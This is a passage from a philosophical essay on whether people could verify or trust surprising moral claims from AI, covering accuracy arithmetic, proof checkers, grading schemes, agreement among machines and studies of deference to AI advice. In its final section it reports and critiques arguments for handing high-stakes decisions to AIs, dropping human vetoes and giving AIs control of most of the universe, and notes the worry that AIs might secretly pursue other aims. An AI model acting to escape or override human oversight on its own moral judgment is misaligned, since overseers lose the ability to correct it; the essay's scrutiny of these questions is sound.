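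Landes and colleagues therefore want AI moral advisers to question people, as Socrates did, rather than tell them what to do. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, favour a similar design, a proposed assistant called SocrAI. Such questioning would solve the problem if the discovery is simple enough. A slave-owner could have understood the case against slavery whether it came from a person or a machine.

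But as Landes and colleagues acknowledge, our patience, knowledge and abilities limit what we can learn in this way. If the machine's reasons filled a million pages, or relied on a concept no human could master, nobody could see for herself that they were good. People can also mistake a clever argument for a good reason. Sonja can check for rain by putting her hand out of the window, but someone persuaded by a machine about ethics can check only whether its premises still seem true to her.

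### How accurate the machine would have to be

If people can't follow the machine's reasons, they need evidence that it is reliable, and they need a great deal of it for a shocking claim. Suppose a machine endorses the claim that having children is wrong. Before that, a woman who hopes to have a child thought there was a 2% chance that the claim was true. She somehow knows that the machine correctly judges 95% of true moral claims and 95% of false ones.

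Out of 1,000 claims as unlikely as this one, we would expect 20 to be true and 980 to be false. The machine would endorse 19 of the true ones (95% of 20) and 49 of the false ones (5% of 980). Only 19 of the 68 claims it endorsed would be true, so the woman should raise her confidence from 2% to about 28% but still think the claim is probably false.

If a claim has probability *p* beforehand and the machine's accuracy is *a*, then its probability after the machine endorses it is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). For the claim about children to reach 90%, the machine's accuracy would have to be about 99.8%. The table shows how endorsement by a machine with 95% accuracy would change the probability of claims that start out more or less plausible.

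| Confidence beforehand | If the machine endorses the claim | If the machine rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 72% |

A reliable machine would therefore be most useful on questions we find difficult. If someone can't decide whether it is wrong to eat animals, the machine's answer should more or less settle the matter for her. The choice between learning nothing and suspecting a fault arises mainly for claims we were already nearly sure about.

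All of these figures depend on knowing how accurate the machine is. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think we can identify moral experts, including artificial ones, by how often they answer moral questions correctly, or by whether the lives of people who took their advice have improved, including morally. But somebody has to decide which answers are correct and what counts as a moral improvement. They reply that non-experts have a good deal of moral practice and can recognize a good argument. That is true, but for the questions on which we most need help, nobody has a set of known correct answers to compare the machine's answers with.

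We could write an answer key ourselves, but it might favor the wrong machine. If we got 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a machine that made no mistakes would score 90% against our key, because we would mark it wrong wherever we were wrong. A machine that repeated our opinions would score 100%, so anyone choosing by score would pick that machine, even though it could teach us nothing.

Using only questions whose answers we are sure of would be safer. The machine would have to answer about 1,500 of these without a mistake before we could be 95% confident that its accuracy on such questions was at least 99.8%. A good machine might manage this. But the claim about children could never have been one of these questions, and a machine that does very well on obvious questions can still do poorly on others, as many people do.

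The woman has reason to doubt the machine, since its claim conflicts with much of what she believes about the value of life. Shafer-Landau's reliabilism might suggest that, if the machine is in fact reliable, she can be justified in believing it without showing that it is, just as we believe a stranger's directions without checking his record. But we trust the stranger when we have no particular reason to think he is wrong. If his directions conflicted with much of what we believed about the area, we would want to know more about him.

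### What a proof checker can and can't confirm

In mathematics, people can check a machine's discovery without trusting the machine. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had that month released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers with very similar formulas that can be computed from an *n* by *n* grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The proofs establish that no fixed power is enough for the permanent. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

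Lean confirms that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. A mathematician who doesn't understand the proof can still be confident of the result, as long as she trusts Lean and has made sure that the statement it checked really is the conjecture. She doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because Lean checks the proof independently. Even if 999 of the AI's 1,000 attempts were invalid, Lean would reject those and accept the valid one.

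A machine could write out a moral argument for Lean too. For example:

1. It is wrong to expose someone to serious harm without her consent, unless this spares somebody a comparable harm.
2. Having a child exposes someone to serious harm without her consent.
3. Having a child usually spares nobody a comparable harm.
4. So it is usually wrong to have a child.

Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but this would not settle whether to believe the conclusion. A parent who finds it absurd can reject premise 1, perhaps because it ignores the good things in a child's life. If the machine gave another argument for premise 1, that argument would need premises too. Nearly all mathematicians accept the axioms their proofs start from, but people who disagree about ethics often disagree about the premises.

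Surprising theorems can follow from unsurprising axioms, and a machine might try to derive surprising moral conclusions in the same way from principles that nearly everyone accepts, such as the moral fixed points. Its conclusions would probably also depend on premises about how to weigh those principles, because the principles hold only other things being equal. Like the guest at the party, the machine would need some way of weighing them against everything else, and it would have to state this as a further premise.

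A proof checker could still help with one kind of moral discovery. A machine might prove that four of someone's beliefs about how many people there should be, and how happy they should be, can't all be true. She could check the proof in Lean and know for certain that at least one of the beliefs was false, though not which one to give up.

### Grounds for trusting the machine

We can't check a surprising moral claim directly, but we might look for a reason to trust the machine that produced it. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog for the research organization Forethought, discusses several ways to get one. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but still thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

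One reason for this optimism is that we already know many things we can't verify. We know that stars still exist after they have moved beyond the part of the universe we can observe, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people have some philosophical ability even though evolution didn't select for it, so engineers who aimed for it should be able to do better.

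The example of the stars is less encouraging than it looks. We believe they still exist because our physics implies it, and we have tested that physics on things we can see. We have no moral theory tested in the same way that we could extend to new cases. The point about evolution also assumes that we have some moral knowledge, which Street and Joyce would not grant to a realist.

Philosophers can recognize work that is better than their own. It is easier to see that Parfit was an excellent philosopher, for example, than to write as well as he did. Bentham's Bulldog suggests using this ability to improve AIs in stages. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and engineers would modify the AIs until they were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would mostly ignore whether they agreed with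 an AI's conclusions, though a sufficiently wrong one, such as that the earth is flat, could count as evidence of bad reasoning.

It is unclear how this ladder would lead to the truth. Howell's Sam wrote one excellent dissertation for utilitarianism and another against it, and a fair grader would give both top marks. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, but replies that a good enough biologist can see that the theory of evolution is true, and that ethics may be similar. Biologists, however, can examine fossils and genes as well as one another's arguments. If the graders do consider conclusions, they will mark down a machine for saying that having children is wrong, even if that is true.

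Graders may also be worse at recognizing quality than the plan requires. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites research showing that people don't always recognize good advice. Even a small risk of error would add up over many generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of choosing a better successor, the chance that ten in a row would do so would be only about 60%. If the ladder went wrong at the fourth step, no human philosopher would be able to notice.

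Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan is one from the researcher Carl Shulman. Engineers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple theories. The engineers would test them on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where we can check the answers, and then put the moral questions to the AI that did best.

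This resembles Shafer-Landau's suggestion that we might trust our moral faculties if they turned out to be the same ones that succeed with colours and numbers, and it has a similar weakness. The tests can't distinguish between two AIs that differ only in their moral starting points. One might begin with the conviction that a surgeon must never kill one patient to save five, and the other that he must always save the greater number, yet they could predict next year's elections equally well. The tests might even favour the wrong method, since an AI that gave no weight to intuitions might do best at physics but would have nothing to start from in ethics.

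Bentham's Bulldog admits that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but thinks that a superintelligence would at least avoid common biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem because we can't picture it. This seems right, and it is a real advantage. We can often show that something is a bias without settling any moral dispute, for example by finding that people will pay no more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. A machine chosen by Shulman's method would probably make fewer such mistakes than we do, but we still wouldn't know how often it was right.

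**Agreement between different machines.** If several AIs reached the same moral conclusion by different routes, Bentham's Bulldog would take this as evidence that they had found the truth. Such evidence could be strong. If two machines are each 95% accurate and make their mistakes independently, the claim about children rises in probability from 2% to about 88% when both endorse it. If a third such machine also endorses it, the probability rises to about 99%.

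But AIs don't make their mistakes independently if they have learned from the same books and websites. If each machine shared half its mistakes with the other, two endorsements would raise the claim's probability only to about 43%. If they shared all their mistakes, the second endorsement would leave it at 28%. Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training text, and counts this in their favour because it gives them somewhere to start. But it also makes their agreement with each other weaker evidence, since they might just be repeating our intuitions.

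Engineers could try to make the machines more independent by training each on different texts, or by leaving out everything people have written about ethics. If the machines still agreed, that would be much better evidence. But a machine that had never encountered a moral opinion might not form any. And machines that did agree might do so only because they all favor simple theories, which could lead them to the same mistaken principle.

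Agreement among machines on a shocking claim would be stronger evidence than agreement on a familiar one, because they could not have copied the claim from most of what they had read. But they might still have reached it by reasoning consistently from premises they had copied, and their agreement would be little evidence that those premises were true.

### How people respond to moral advice from AI

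People already ask AI models for moral advice, whether or not anyone has a good way to test it, though they say they are cautious about it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, with over 2,600 participants, which found that participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. But what people say about an adviser is a poor predictor of whether they follow its advice.

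Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three experiments in which participants in the United Kingdom judged everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a slider to show what the person should do, from −50 (most selfish) to 50 (most altruistic).

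In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. The AI model GPT-4o had written all of it, but half of the participants thought it came from a person with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Who they thought had written the advice made no detectable difference, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1).

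In the second experiment, 490 people asked a system called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave half the participants sensible answers and the other half absurd ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. Participants rated the quality of the absurd version at −33 and the sensible version at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. They then read the system's advice on a dilemma they had already answered, and answered it again.

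Selfish advice moved answers further in the selfish direction than altruistic advice did, by about 24 points among people who had seen the sensible version and about 29 points among those who had seen the absurd one. The difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance. So seeing the adviser's bad record for themselves a few minutes earlier did not noticeably reduce its influence on participants.

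The third experiment tested whether people were responding to the reasons in the advice. All 663 participants received selfish advice, which came in three versions:

- With good reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for future purchases, and that the uncle would probably understand.
- With no reasons, only a recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma.
- With absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200.

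Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Combined, the groups given these two versions moved from an average of 25.3 to 16.9, about 8 points in the selfish direction. Advice with absurd reasons backfired, moving people about 7 points in the altruistic direction. Overall, the version of the advice had a moderate effect on how far people moved (partial η² = 0.10). Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, follow it because the AI recommended it.

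The participants who received no reasons may not have been simply deferring. The dilemma itself includes the main reason for selling the laptop online, which is an extra $100. The recommendation may have led some people to give that reason more weight, much as Rahij's joke led Sonja to look at her statistics again. But other research also suggests that people pay little attention to where moral advice comes from. In a dissertation with four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advisers were, and people often changed their minds when the advice opposed their first answer.

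These experiments were about laptops and used cars, so they don't show how people would respond to a claim that overturned their whole morality. They do suggest that people would be slow to notice if a machine were wrong in a way that sounded reasonable. If its advice sounded absurd, they would probably reject it, even if it were true.

### Acting on a claim that nobody can check

Someone who can't check a machine's moral claim still has to decide what to do about it. She could treat it as a warning, as Ruth might treat Dinah's advice. If there is a 28% chance that some practice is seriously wrong and giving it up is a small sacrifice, she can reasonably give it up without believing the claim. Forgoing children is a large sacrifice, so the woman who wanted a child would need much stronger evidence.

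The problem is more complicated when a moral claim would govern how everyone lives. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that any current moral theory is the whole truth. He argues that even if we were very confident we had found the true theory, we would have no reliable way to communicate this to others. Following Rawls, he thinks reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, and that evidence and argument are unlikely to make them all agree. Building a powerful AI to follow a single moral theory would therefore impose that theory on people who reject it, and could lead to domination.

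Gabriel would look instead for fair principles that people could accept for different reasons. Human rights are one candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights protect welfare. Another approach is to ask which principles people would choose for AI if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Constructivists use hypothetical choices like this one to explain what makes moral claims true, but Gabriel uses it only to find rules that are fair to people who disagree, so a realist can accept his proposal.

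A realist might object that governments have sometimes been right to impose a moral truth, as when they abolished slavery without first persuading every slave-owner. Gabriel himself allows that AI may need built-in limits against oppressive practices, even in societies that widely support them. But abolitionists could give reasons that anyone could follow, and they persuaded many people. If nobody can follow the machine's reasons, those who impose its conclusions are taking them on faith and forcing everyone else to live by them.

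*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions anyway. Nearly every past society did terrible things it considered acceptable, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. AI advice alone might not help, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. Before any handover, the essay requires strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims. The AIs must also be good at philosophy, be willing to change their minds, and have already done well with less important decisions.

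Bentham's Bulldog expects that the AIs' moral conclusions might seem alien to us, and gives two main replies. The first is that human values will change enormously over thousands of years anyway, unless we fix our present ones permanently, which would be as bad as if the ancient Egyptians had fixed theirs. The second is that a true moral claim describes something we ought to care about, so if our aims conflict with it, we should change our aims.

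Shafer-Landau could agree with the second reply, since he thinks moral facts necessarily give us reasons to act. But that reply is meant for people who know a claim is true and don't care, so it doesn't help people who can't tell whether the claim is true. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that once we are confident the AIs are good at philosophy, we can ask them whether what they value is objectively valuable. Our confidence would have to come from the tests proposed in Forethought's other essay, and those can't distinguish an AI with true moral premises from an equally clever one with false premises.

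The essay also compares keeping a human veto over wise AIs to giving a beginner a veto over the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, who was world champion for ten years. The beginner should defer to Carlsen, and he can know this from Carlsen's wins without understanding any of the moves. But people have no comparable record of an AI's correct answers to moral questions.

Dividing up the universe would limit the damage from a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could keep control of the solar system and other nearby resources, while the AIs decided what to do with the rest. Bostrom had earlier proposed setting aside the Milky Way for us and letting the machine turn the other galaxies into hedonium. He thought this was compatible with "placing great weight on morality", since nearly all of the possible good would still come about.

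Haggstrom objects that what happens in other galaxies has no bearing on what we ought to do with this one. If the machine is right, keeping the Milky Way might mean that 10²⁴ beings flourish there when 10⁴⁵ even happier ones could have. Plenty of happy beings elsewhere would not excuse this, just as the billions of people still alive don't excuse a murder. Haggstrom admits that he would also prefer to keep the Milky Way, but he doubts that this is consistent with taking morality as seriously as Bostrom claims to.

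The objection is strong if we know that the machine is right, but if we don't, it makes sense to keep a galaxy in reserve in case it is wrong. The reserve protects only the beings who live in it, though. If the machine were mistaken about what is good, or about which things can feel pleasure, it might still fill the rest of the universe with something worthless, or with suffering.

Bentham's Bulldog would therefore prefer an early handover to be reversible, with a legal process for humans to take back control. That would be a valuable safeguard if an AI started doing things that everyone could see were wrong. But people could also use it to stop an AI that had discovered a shocking moral truth, and they would have no way to tell the two cases apart.
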